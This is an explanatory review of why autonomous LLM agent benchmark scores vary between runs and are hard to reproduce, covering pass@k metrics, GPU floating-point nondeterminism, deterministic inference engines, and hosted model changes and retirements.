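# Studying autonomous AI agents: reproducibility, variation between runs, and the open scientific questions

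## What an agent experiment consists of and what it means to reproduce one

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools to act on something outside itself, such as a code repository, a simulated shop or a website. Textbooks define an agent more broadly, as anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) points out that this definition includes a thermostat. Researchers measure agents by giving them a fixed list of tasks and counting how many they complete. The same agent often gets a different score when it repeats the same tasks, and a second laboratory may be unable to rebuild the first one's test.

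### One attempt, from prompt to score

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) includes parts of the record of an attempt that illustrates every component. The task came from a user's request for a small change to Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django's Paginator class splits a long list into pages, and the user wanted ordinary Python loops to run over those pages directly. The agent had to add the method this requires, `__iter__`.

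An *evaluation harness* starts the agent on each task, limits its resources and records the result. Here the agent received the user's request and a snapshot of Django's code from before the developers' own fix. The snapshot and the machine that holds it make up the *environment*, which is whatever the agent acts on.

The agent has two parts, a *model* and a *scaffold*. The scaffold is the set of prompts, tools and control code that lets a text generator act. Bjarnason and colleagues used Qwen3-32B as the model, which they could run on their own machines because its weights are public. They wrote a minimal scaffold, nano-agent, themselves. Some papers, including *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026), call the scaffold the harness, a term that can be confused with the evaluation harness.

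The scaffold sent the model the request along with its own instructions. The model generated text one *token* (a word or a piece of one) at a time, choosing each based on all the text before it. It reasoned about where Django might define the class, then wrote a tool call, a command to search the file `django/core/paginator.py`, whose path it had assumed. The scaffold ran the command in the environment and added the output to the conversation. The model then wrote its next command, and the loop continued until there was a *patch*, a file listing the lines to change. The assumed path was right, but the patch put the new method in the wrong place and introduced a Python syntax error.

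A *grader* decides whether an attempt succeeded. It can be a script, a person or another language model; here it was a set of unit tests, small programs that check the behaviour of the code. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* notes that the agent never sees these tests. Under the rule from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a task counts as resolved only if every test passes once the patch is applied. At least one of the tests fails on the old code, and others, a median of 51 per task, check that the patch has not broken what already worked. The Django attempt did not meet this rule, so it scored zero. According to *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026), the official grading service counts a partial fix, a fix that breaks something else and a missing patch equally as failures.

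The complete record of an attempt is its *trajectory*. Bjarnason and colleagues treat it as a single string of tokens that starts with the opening prompt, then alternates between the model's text and the environment's reply, ending with the last reply. This description fits scaffolds that only append text. Many commercial scaffolds summarise or drop older material when the conversation grows long, so the model then works from less than the full trajectory.

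Bjarnason and colleagues also ran the same agent on the same task a second time. They had set the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to 0, so the model should always have picked the most likely one. The first 93 tokens were identical. At the 94th, the wording diverged, and one attempt planned to "search for" the class while the other planned to "check" the source code. The second attempt's first command then searched a whole directory instead of one file, and that attempt ended with a correct patch. They picked this pair as an illustration, so it shows how a trivial difference can lead one attempt to fail and another to succeed, but not how often this happens.

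### From attempts to a score

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A *run* is one attempt by one agent, and a *full run* covers every task once. The main result is usually the share of tasks solved in a full run. This share varies when the same agent repeats the full run, and the standard deviation across these repeats is the *run-to-run spread*.

Two further measures describe what happens when an agent gets several tries. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all $k$ succeed, each averaged over tasks. If an agent solves a task in $c$ of $m$ attempts, the estimates for that task are

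$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

The same agent can look capable or unreliable depending on whether the reader needs at least one attempt to succeed or all of them. If an agent solves a task in 4 of 10 attempts, its pass@1 is 0.40. Its pass@2, the chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds, is 1 − 15/45, or 0.67, while its pass^2, the chance that both succeed, is 6/45, or 0.13.

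An agent's score can also stay steady while the set of tasks it solves changes from run to run. In an early example, *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six full runs of one agent, built on GPT-4, over 300 coding tasks. The six scores all fell between 17.3 and 18.7 percent, but the agent solved 32.7 percent of the tasks in at least one run.

In a question-and-answer test, the model receives a question and returns text, and a script compares the text with an answer key. The result depends only on the model, the system that serves it and the scoring script. In an agent test, the result also depends on the environment, which can affect every step, and the model's early output determines what it reads later. Even the order of the tasks can matter. One benchmark includes a copy of the discussion site Reddit that limits how often a user may post. Kapoor and colleagues explain in *AI Agents That Matter*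 that posting tasks are much more likely to fail if the harness runs them one after another, however good the agent is.

### Repeating, reproducing, replicating

A team *repeats* an experiment when it runs its own setup again. Another team *reproduces* the experiment by running the same setup, normally with the first team's code, or *replicates* it by testing the same claim with a new setup.

Older papers may use "reproducibility" and "replicability" the other way round, because the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main learned society in computing, swapped its definitions of the two terms in 2020 (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*). Plesser (2018), in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, traces the confusion to two traditions. Computational scientists used "reproducing" to mean running the same software on the same data. Analytical chemists had long used "reproducibility"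 for agreement between different laboratories, with different staff and glassware, and "repeatability" for agreement between one student's results from five titrations done in quick succession.

The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) sets a strict standard for ordinary computation. In many cases, rerunning the original code on the original data should produce "near bitwise agreement". An agent experiment can miss that standard on the first repeat, as the two Django attempts did. ACM's wording, which requires the same measurement "with stated precision", suits agents better. Bjarnason and colleagues ran one agent, the model Devstral-2 in nano-agent, through 500 tasks ten times and got an average score of 63.5 percent with a run-to-run spread of 1.1 points. Reporting the spread lets another team check the result, which it could not sensibly do with a single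 score alone.

An agent's final output is often much easier to reproduce than the process that led to it. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. When they reran a delivered program from scratch, its accuracy score was within about 0.0002 of the original in the cases they checked, whereas scores from separate attempts by the agents differed by 0.01 to 0.04. Rerunning a saved patch or program can confirm that it was graded correctly, but not that the agent would produce anything as good again.

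Each part of the setup can go wrong in its own way.

The model can break all three. It can give different outputs for the same input, which prevents an exact repeat, and a model behind a company's interface may also change from one week to the next. While building a shared system for testing agents, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found that some providers replace a model's weights without notice or a change of name. Services that resell access to many models may also serve versions stored at different numerical precision under one name. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed every version number they could, but the provider chose which build of the model ran, and they have no record of it. Running a model with public weights on a team's own machines removes this problem, but not the variation between attempts.

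If a team freezes its scaffold, the scaffold causes little trouble when the team repeats its own experiment, but it often prevents other teams from reproducing or replicating the result. To reproduce it, another team needs the exact code, and even that may stop working. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* describes an update to OpenAI's interface that removed one setting and broke several scaffolds. Replication is harder still. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5 percent in nano-agent but 34.9 percent on the same tasks in a scaffold called R2E-Gym. The claim that Devstral-2 solves nearly two thirds of these tasks would therefore fail to replicate in R2E-Gym, even with both measurements correct, because the result depends on the scaffold as well as the model.

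A container, which packages a repository with the software it needs, can start every attempt from the same state. A live website can change between attempts, so even a repeat the next day may start from a different state. Results can also vary when the starting state is the same. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, resets the software to an identical state before each run, yet one model scored 0.80 on one run of an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 on another. The reset does not control timing, such as how quickly a page loads, so some of the difference may not come from the model.

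The evaluation harness can make an experiment hard to reproduce, mostly because papers rarely report details such as time limits, memory, task order, and which tasks were included. The research group Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, those it could validate on its own machines, and substantially upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. A score from Epoch and a score from a company's announcement can therefore come from different experiments, even if both are reported under the same benchmark name. The SWE-bench website addresses this with a default view that shows every model in the same scaffold.

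Unit tests usually give the same result each time they grade the same patch, but a language model used as a grader may not, so the score can change even when the agent's work is identical.

### The benchmarks that recur

Seven benchmarks recur in research on this problem. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bug reports and feature requests from real Python projects, which professional developers checked for clear descriptions and fair tests. In Terminal-Bench, the agent completes tasks by typing commands in a terminal. In tau-bench, the agent does customer service, for an airline for instance, by talking with a simulated customer and consulting a database. GAIA consists of questions that require web search and several steps of reasoning. WebArena has 812 tasks on copies of six kinds of website, which the tester hosts. WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web use public websites as they are on the day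 of the test. One type of task in Online-Mind2Web is applying the right filters in an online shop.

SWE-bench Verified has lost much of its value as a measure of the best models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls it "increasingly contaminated", meaning that models have been trained on material from the benchmark. It is still useful for studying variation between runs, because its tasks stay fixed and a test suite grades the results, but the amount of variation may be different on tasks that a model has partly memorised than on new ones.

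### Earlier history

The problem is older than language-model agents. Around 2018 it affected deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to play a game or move a simulated body. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the program's random choices. They divided the ten results into two groups of five and averaged each. A standard test found a significant difference between the two averages (p = 0.0016), even though the groups differed only in their random seeds. Results also varied between three published implementations of the algorithm, which reached average scores of 1,939, 834 and 205 on this task with the same network design. At the time, researchers commonly averaged fewer than five trials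 or reported only the best few.

Henderson and colleagues asked for more trials, significance tests and full disclosure of settings, and all three requests also apply to agent experiments. But their runs differed because each one trained a new network, whereas a language-model agent normally has fixed weights during a test, and differences between runs arise while it works.

*AI Agents That Matter*, which first circulated in 2024, brought the argument to language-model agents. The models it tested are long out of date, but its reasons why agent tests are harder to reproduce than text-only tests still apply. Scoring scripts assumed a particular agent design, so developers wrote their own. Developers also adapted benchmarks meant for plain language models, each in a different way. HumanEval, for example, lacked example tests for three of its 164 short programming problems, and some teams dropped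 those three while another wrote the missing tests. Environments added hidden dependencies such as the posting limit. The lack of a common standard led to errors in published code, some of which marked failed tasks as solved. Runs were also expensive. At the limit of $4 per task that SWE-agent's developers had set, one pass through the more than 2,000 tasks of the original SWE-bench could cost over $8,000, which helps explain why so few papers gave error bars.

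### What rests on a few points

People often use these scores to judge small differences. Researchers keep a new training method because it raised the score by two or three points, and leaderboards rank systems on even smaller gaps. Bjarnason and colleagues found a gap of 2.2 to 6.0 points between the lowest and highest of ten full runs of an unchanged agent. A reported rise from 31 to 33 percent may therefore be only variation between runs. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* (2026) criticizes evaluators for often treating language models as if they always gave the same output, while using the results for fine comparisons and deployment decisions.

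Companies read the same leaderboards to choose an agent, but they need different information. A firm that wants an agent to handle refunds without supervision should care about pass^k, and it can't estimate that from a single run. It should also care about cost, which many leaderboards leave out.

These measurements also inform safety decisions. OpenAI writes that tracking progress in autonomous software engineering is an important part of its Preparedness Framework, the policy by which it decides what safeguards a model needs before release. If a low score counts as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, one unlucky run could make a dangerous model look safe. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, is more relevant here because a person who wants to misuse an agent can run it again.

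## Laboratory tests of the model alone: why the same input gives different outputs

The two attempts at the Django task diverged at the 94th token, before the agent had run any commands, so the environment cannot have caused the difference. Engineers found the cause by testing models without tools. They sent the same prompt many times, or to different machines, and compared the outputs.

### From a rounding error to a different text

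A model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities to choose the next token. At temperature 0, the software picks the token with the highest score, so identical scores would always give identical text. But the scores can differ slightly between runs, because the result of a long sum on a computer depends on the order in which the terms are added.

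Teams commonly run models in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The next number after 1 that BF16 can hold is about 1.0078, and the processor rounds anything in between to the nearer of the two. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 to show that the order of addition can therefore change the total. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. FP32, a 32-bit format with about seven significant digits, gives the same total in both orders here, but its totals can also depend on the order with other numbers.

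A graphics processor (GPU) computes many such sums for each token and divides them among its cores in whatever way is fastest. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. If the GPU has only one sum to do, it splits the work between two cores by computing (a + b) + (c + d). If it has four sums to do, it gives each core whole sums, which the core adds from left to right. The amount of work waiting depends on the *batch*, the group of requests that a server processes together.

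The order also depends on the hardware. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran the same automatic tuning procedure on three types of Nvidia GPU. The procedure selected the same way of dividing the work on all three for only three of nine matrix sizes. When a model is split across several GPUs, each computes part of a sum, so the number of GPUs also affects the order.

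*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, attributes the differences in output to changes in the batch of requests a server processes together. It rejects an explanation that used to be common, that GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order and the GPU adds up their results as they arrive, and quotes a version of it from Yuan and colleagues' paper. The same matrix multiplication on a GPU gave exactly the same bits 1,000 times in a row, and the operations a model needs to produce text normally avoid any step that depends on which core finishes first. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would therefore give the same outputs, but each user controls only one of those requests, and other people's traffic changes the batch. Yuan and colleagues' experiments are compatible with this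 account, since they deliberately varied batch size and hardware.

The same input can still give different outputs on a private server, because an evaluation harness usually runs many tasks at once and their requests reach the server at slightly different times in each run.

Most of these tiny differences do not change the output, because the most likely token is usually far more probable than the next. They matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In one pair of answers from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. On a different setup, it gave "have" 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent, and the sentence continued differently.

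Cooper and colleagues measured how common near-ties are. Across 2.6 million tokens, the leader was at most about 11 percent more likely than the runner-up in roughly 1 percent of cases. Changing the GPU type shifted that ratio by a median of about 6 percent in BF16, enough to flip some of them. If each token has a chance $p$ of flipping, the chance that a text of $L$ tokens contains at least one flip is

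$$1 - (1 - p)^L$$

With $p$ = 0.002, for instance, 18 percent of 100-token texts and 86 percent of 1,000-token texts would diverge. The formula is rough, and with measured values it typically predicted about one and a half times the observed divergence. But it explains why long outputs are the most likely to diverge, which matters for agents because they write a great deal of text.

After a flip, the changed token becomes part of the model's input for the rest of the text. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large model with public weights, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After 1,000 tokens there were 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

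### How much the scores move

Yuan and colleagues tested whether such differences affect benchmark results. They ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters at temperature 0 on mathematics and programming problems. Two were reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Each model ran in twelve setups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They ran every setup in BF16, in FP16 (a 16-bit format with slightly finer rounding than BF16) and in FP32.

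The table shows standard deviations across the twelve setups on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. They are in percentage points for accuracy and in tokens for answer length.

| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Answer length, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 |
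| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 |

The paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, and its abstract reports "up to 9% variation in accuracy". That figure is a standard deviation, so the gap between the best and worst setups was larger. The test is also so small that one problem is worth 3.3 points, which makes 9 points fewer than three problems.

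On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same reasoning model's accuracy varied by only 1.04 points in BF16, although more than 90 percent of its answers diverged at some point. Evidently, most of the changed answers were still marked the same way, or the gains and losses cancelled out. Assuming the same of agents would be risky, because their early output also determines what they read later.

Cooper and colleagues later compared three GPU types, using three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks. In BF16, the output text differed between at least one pair of GPUs for 31 to 100 percent of problems. Repeats on a single GPU, where only the batch composition changed, differed in at most about 25 percent of comparisons. A laboratory that reproduces another team's test on different hardware should therefore expect more divergence than that team saw between its own runs.

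Running everything in FP32 nearly solves the problem (2.2 percent of MATH500 answers diverged) but doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues' remedy, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits one layer at a time, just before each multiplication. It kept divergence below 3.4 percent and used 34 percent less memory than full FP32.

Finer rounding makes flips rarer but doesn't eliminate them. Cooper and colleagues found that the number of tokens at risk shrinks in proportion to the rounding error, so ten times the precision means a tenth of the flips. Their system, ReproFuse, also fixes the order of addition in the matrix multiplications. One of the 381,426 tokens that Qwen3-4B generated on a set of school mathematics problems still flipped, and they traced it to a part of the model where they had not fixed the order of addition.

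### Deterministic software and its price

Thinking Machines Lab's solution keeps the fast 16-bit formats and makes the calculation *batch-invariant*, meaning that the order of addition for a request stays the same however many other requests the server is handling. Three operations needed new code. For matrix multiplication and a step that rescales numbers inside the model, it was mostly enough to always divide the work the same way. Attention, in which the model weighs the earlier tokens, was harder because the sum grows with the text and a fast server splits it according to how many cores are free. The lab instead fixed the size of the pieces, so a sum over 1,000 earlier tokens always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

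With these changes, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. In a separate speed test, generating 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each took 26 seconds without the changes and 55 seconds with them, which fell to 42 seconds after the lab improved its attention code.

SGLang and vLLM, both widely used open-source inference engines, now offer such a mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes tests in which the ordinary engine produced up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials, while the deterministic mode always produced only one. vLLM's documentation page, *Batch Invariance*, still labels its version a beta feature and lists the models on which the developers have validated it.

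The slowdown depends heavily on the workload. LMSYS measured an average slowdown of 34 percent with an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU. Zhao and colleagues, who tested much larger models, found that vLLM's mode cut throughput by up to 74 percent. Their alternative, CoRun, processes each prompt separately and then pads every batch to the same size with dummy entries, so that the fast ordinary code always adds in the same order. They support it with a mathematical proof, but the test they report used answers of at most eight tokens, which is very short compared with an agent's trajectory.

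In *LLM-42* (2026), the server instead generates text the fast way, checks it against a fixed calculation and redoes any part that differs. This adds work only for requests that need determinism. Zhao and colleagues found this method slower than vLLM's deterministic mode when every request needed determinism, as in a benchmark run.

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested whether the production modes work as their names suggest. They varied four things that a server may change on its own: the batch, how it splits a long prompt, whether it reads a passage as part of a prompt or generates it token by token, and whether it reuses stored results from an earlier request. The last two matter for agents because a scaffold typically sends the growing conversation back to the model at every step, and the server may still have the earlier part in memory or have to recompute it.

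Qin and colleagues compared 784 pairs of score lists for each configuration, bit by bit. On Llama3.1-8B, vLLM's mode matched every time, and so did SGLang's with one of the two attention programs they tried. With the other, SGLang's mode matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between reading and generating. On Gemma3-4B, every production configuration failed in all four categories. vLLM's list of validated models includes Llama 3.1 but not Gemma 3, which is a reason to take the list literally. The test was very strict, because scores can differ without changing any token. Qin and colleagues' own engine, Vosti, matched in every comparison on seven models, and they support it with computer-checked proofs.

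| System | Reported price | Where determinism stops |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, batch-invariant mode | Up to 74% less throughput (Zhao and colleagues) | Validated models only; beta |
| SGLang, deterministic mode | 34% slower on average (LMSYS) | Depends on the model and the attention program |
| CoRun | 15–324% more throughput than vLLM's mode | Fixed hardware and software versions |
| Vosti | 1.14–2.20 times faster than vLLM's mode in simulated agent sessions, slower than SGLang's | One GPU, fixed hardware and software |
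| LayerCast | 34% less memory than full FP32 | Rare flips remain |
| ReproFuse | 1.17–3.1 times faster than LayerCast | Does not fix the order in attention |

Only LayerCast and ReproFuse address differences between types of GPU. A second laboratory replaying a run from one of the other four needs the same hardware and software versions as the first.

### Hosted models

All these remedies require control of the server, but many agent studies use a model that a company hosts, so the experiment depends on what the company does with it. Kapoor and colleagues came across their cases of swapped weights, mixed precision and altered interfaces while building their leaderboard, so their record shows that such changes happen but not how often.

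In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) measured how often hosted endpoints change (an endpoint is one model at one provider). Some providers return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. Every hour for more than four months, the team sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints, requested one token, and stored the probabilities. These fluctuate even when the endpoint hasn't changed, for the reasons above, so the researchers compared averages. To decide whether two sets of samples differed, they pooled them, split the pool at random many times, and checked how often a random split produced a gap as large as the real one.

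The hosting company Fireworks had nine likely changes on 14 endpoints, or 2.2 per endpoint per year. Chutes had eleven likely changes on 71 endpoints, or 0.8 per endpoint per year. Both companies mainly serve models with public weights, so choosing such a model does not guarantee stability if someone else runs it. At these rates, if a team tests one scaffold in spring and a rival scaffold in autumn, there is a fair chance that the endpoint changes in between, and the team could mistake the effect of that change for a difference between the scaffolds.

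The method can't distinguish new weights from a new GPU or a hidden change to the instructions that the provider adds, and it doesn't show whether the model got better or worse at any task. In laboratory tests it could detect a single step of further training, which might have no visible effect on an agent. It works only where providers return probabilities, which was true of 23 percent of the endpoints Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, so it is worth running alongside an experiment where it works. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that needs only the text, at about a thirtieth of the cost of comparable methods, and demonstrates it on 131 endpoints.

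When a provider retires a model, the change is easier to see, but researchers can't work around it. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract the names of the models used in 74,029 papers on language processing, and matched them with the providers' official dates for deprecation (the announcement that a version will be withdrawn) and shutdown. Of the 20,575 papers that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 71.6 percent used at least one version that the provider had since deprecated, and 34.3 percent used at least one that had shut down by June 2026.

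Many of these papers tested several models, so losing one does not always rule out replicating the result. In 1,348 papers, or 6.6 percent, every such closed model was no longer available. Only 14 percent of mentions of closed models gave an exact version, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 instead of GPT-4o. For the rest, a reader can't be sure which model produced the numbers, even if the provider still offers one under that name. Dong and colleagues propose that every paper state the exact version, the platform, the model's status, its cost and a plan for replicating the work after the model is retired.

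The pattern also appears in biomedical research. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) reports that 41.6 percent of 8,931 mentions of AI models referred to a model with a confirmed retirement date within two years of the citing paper's publication. In 256 cases, the model had been retired before the citing paper was published.

Providers can also retire models much faster. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) is a research team's audit of its own study, which used fifteen hosted models between 30 May and 11 June 2026. By 17 August the provider had retired ten of them. The team had blamed certain failures on whole families of models. The audit raised other possible causes, such as a time limit too short for models that reason at length, but the team could no longer rerun the original models to check. It could still re-examine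 their raw outputs, which it had kept.

### A run that repeats exactly is still one draw

If the Django agent had run on a fully deterministic engine, both attempts would have ended the same way, but the method doesn't favor the correct patch over the syntax error. The engine settles near-ties by adding numbers in a fixed order, which is unrelated to programming skill. Another equally valid order could settle them differently.

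Changes to the prompt have the same effect, even when they are irrelevant to the task. Cooper and colleagues discovered one such change by accident. The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so tests that ran past midnight used slightly different prompts. Up to 37.6 percent of problems then produced different texts on setups that would otherwise have agreed completely. The date change affected the systems built for reproducibility as well as the ordinary one, because those systems guarantee the same output only for the same input.

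Ten deterministic full runs of an agent will therefore give the same score ten times, but the zero spread between runs does not show how precisely that score measures the agent's ability. Similarly, if a developer rewrites one sentence of a scaffold's instructions and the score rises by two points, determinism rules out server load as the cause. It does not show that the new sentence is better, because a meaningless rewording might have changed the score just as much.

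Deterministic runs also take longer. Three take about as long as four ordinary runs at LMSYS's average slowdown, and just one takes nearly as long as four at the worst slowdown reported by Zhao and colleagues. A team that wants to know how good an agent is will usually learn more by using that time for extra ordinary runs. Yuan and colleagues similarly recommend sampling repeatedly at a temperature above 0 and reporting the average with error bars, or using FP32 if only a single run at temperature 0 is possible.

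Determinism is more useful for finding faults and for checking someone else's record. If an agent deletes the wrong file, an engineer can reproduce the error by replaying the attempt. Determinism also does not require temperature 0, because SGLang and vLLM both accept a *seed*, a number that fixes the random draws, with each request. A team can run an agent with ten different seeds, report the spread, and let another team with the same setup replay any of the ten. The replay can confirm that the record is genuine, but not that the software ran the model properly, since an engine that always returned the same meaningless token would also be deterministic, as Qin and colleagues point out.

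For an agent to repeat a run exactly, the environment must also return identical output each time. Many ordinary commands print the time, a process number or the name of a temporary file. The scaffold passes that output to the model, and a small difference in it can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, as the date did in the Llama prompt.

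## Repeated runs of an unchanged agent

Researchers measure how much an agent's score varies by running the complete agent many times without changing anything. Laboratory tests explain how two attempts can diverge after identical input, but they don't show how much that divergence affects the score, since many changes of wording make no difference to whether a patch passes its tests.

### Ten full runs on 500 tasks

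The two Django attempts come from the largest experiment of this kind. Bjarnason and colleagues combined three models with two scaffolds and two temperatures, and gave each of the twelve combinations ten full runs of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts and 1.88 million tool calls. Each model ran at its developer's recommended temperature and at 0. Two of the models, Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training on coding tasks), ran on the team's own machines. The third, the much larger Devstral-2, ran on the servers of its developer, Mistral.

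The table gives the average score and the run-to-run spread, in percentage points.

| Model | Temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 23.9 ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 16.4 ± 1.2 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 34.9 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0 | 63.8 ± 1.6 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

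The median spread is 1.5 points. The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs is larger, at 2.2 to 6.0 points, but it grows with the number of runs, so the spread is better for comparing studies. Bjarnason and colleagues mention another team's training experiments on the same benchmark, where the median spread was 1.2 points.

Temperature 0 did not reduce the spread between runs in any of the six pairs, and in four of them the spread was larger. Ten runs give a standard deviation only to within about a quarter of its value, so the increases may well be due to chance. DeepSWE-preview scored 11 points lower at temperature 0 in nano-agent and 15 points lower in R2E-Gym, while Devstral-2 scored about the same at both temperatures.

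Temperature 0 probably helps so little because attempts still diverge early. In nano-agent, the median pair of DeepSWE-preview attempts diverged at the 5th token at the recommended temperature and at the 56th at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B the figures were 9 and 32, so the Django pair, which matched for 93 tokens, diverged later than most. In the typical pair, the first difference falls within the first 1 percent of the trajectory at either temperature. Temperature 0 adds only a sentence or two to the text that two attempts share before they diverge.

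Bjarnason and colleagues infer that repeated attempts should vary more on longer tasks, because an early difference has more steps in which to grow. This is plausible, but they did not compare the variation on long and short tasks. The timing of the first difference can't show whether they are right, because attempts diverge early whether or not they end in the same result.

### How many tasks change their result

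The difference between pass@k and pass^k is the share of tasks on which k attempts include at least one success and at least one failure. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4 percent of tasks on a single attempt. Its pass@5 was 52.9 percent and its pass^5 was 15.5 percent, so 37.4 percent of tasks had mixed results. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, pass@5 was 76.2 percent and pass^5 was 49.1 percent, so 27.1 percent of tasks had mixed results.

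The paper's introduction gives a smaller number, a gap of up to 24.9 points between "optimistic and pessimistic scenarios". According to the results section, that figure is the gain from pass@1 to pass@5 for Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature 0. It excludes the drop from pass@1 to pass^5, and the paper's DeepSWE-preview figures show a larger full gap.

Even so, most tasks had the same result in all five attempts. If DeepSWE-preview had had the same 34.4 percent chance of success on every task, about 87 percent of tasks would have shown mixed results, instead of 37 percent. The agent failed nearly half the tasks all five times. Pass@5 also overstates how much retries would help in practice, because it relies on hidden tests to identify a successful attempt, while a developer without those tests has to choose among the five patches.

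In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) found a higher share of mixed results on a small set of tasks. They work at Explyt, which makes a coding assistant, and built the benchmark partly to catch faults in it overnight. The benchmark has 16 programming scenarios. A second language model plays the user in each, once as a neutral person and once as an irritable one, which gives 32 test points. Over five runs with the model GLM-5.1, 15 points passed the automatic checks every time, one failed every time, and the other 16 gave mixed results. Two randomly chosen attempts at the same test point give different results about 26 percent of the time.

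The benchmark's overall quality index barely moved, with a mean of 67.3 out of 100 and a spread of 0.9. The index averages six equally weighted parts, one of which is the automatic checks, so a six-point swing in the pass rate shifts the index by one point. The other five parts are scores from a language model acting as judge, and they were steadier. Podivilov and colleagues attribute 60.5 percent of the index's variance to the automatic checks. Half the benchmark was unstable, which is more than the small set of unstable points they describe. However, they chose GLM-5.1 because it was good enough to finish many scenarios and inconsistent enough to show variation, so half is not a rate to expect of agents in general. The simulated user also varies from run to run, and the results count that variation as the agent's.

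### Hard questions are not always the unstable ones

In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) repeated each question far more often, 64 times for most models. They used the 165 public questions of GAIA, which come in three levels of difficulty, and 50 questions from FRAMES, a benchmark whose questions require combining information from several documents. Their main measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between questions rather than between attempts at the same question.

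They report that the ICC for GPT-4o fell to 0.304 on GAIA's hardest level, and call single-run results there "essentially unreliable". A more direct measure is the chance that two attempts at the same question disagree, which we can calculate from their figures as twice the variance within questions. The last row of the table covers FRAMES. Both models had web search throughout.

| Questions | GPT-4o: accuracy | ICC | Two attempts disagree | GPT-5: accuracy | ICC | Two attempts disagree |
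|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1 | 22.7% | 0.561 | 16% | 62.3% | 0.774 | 11% |
| GAIA level 2 | 23.2% | 0.662 | 12% | 54.2% | 0.745 | 13% |
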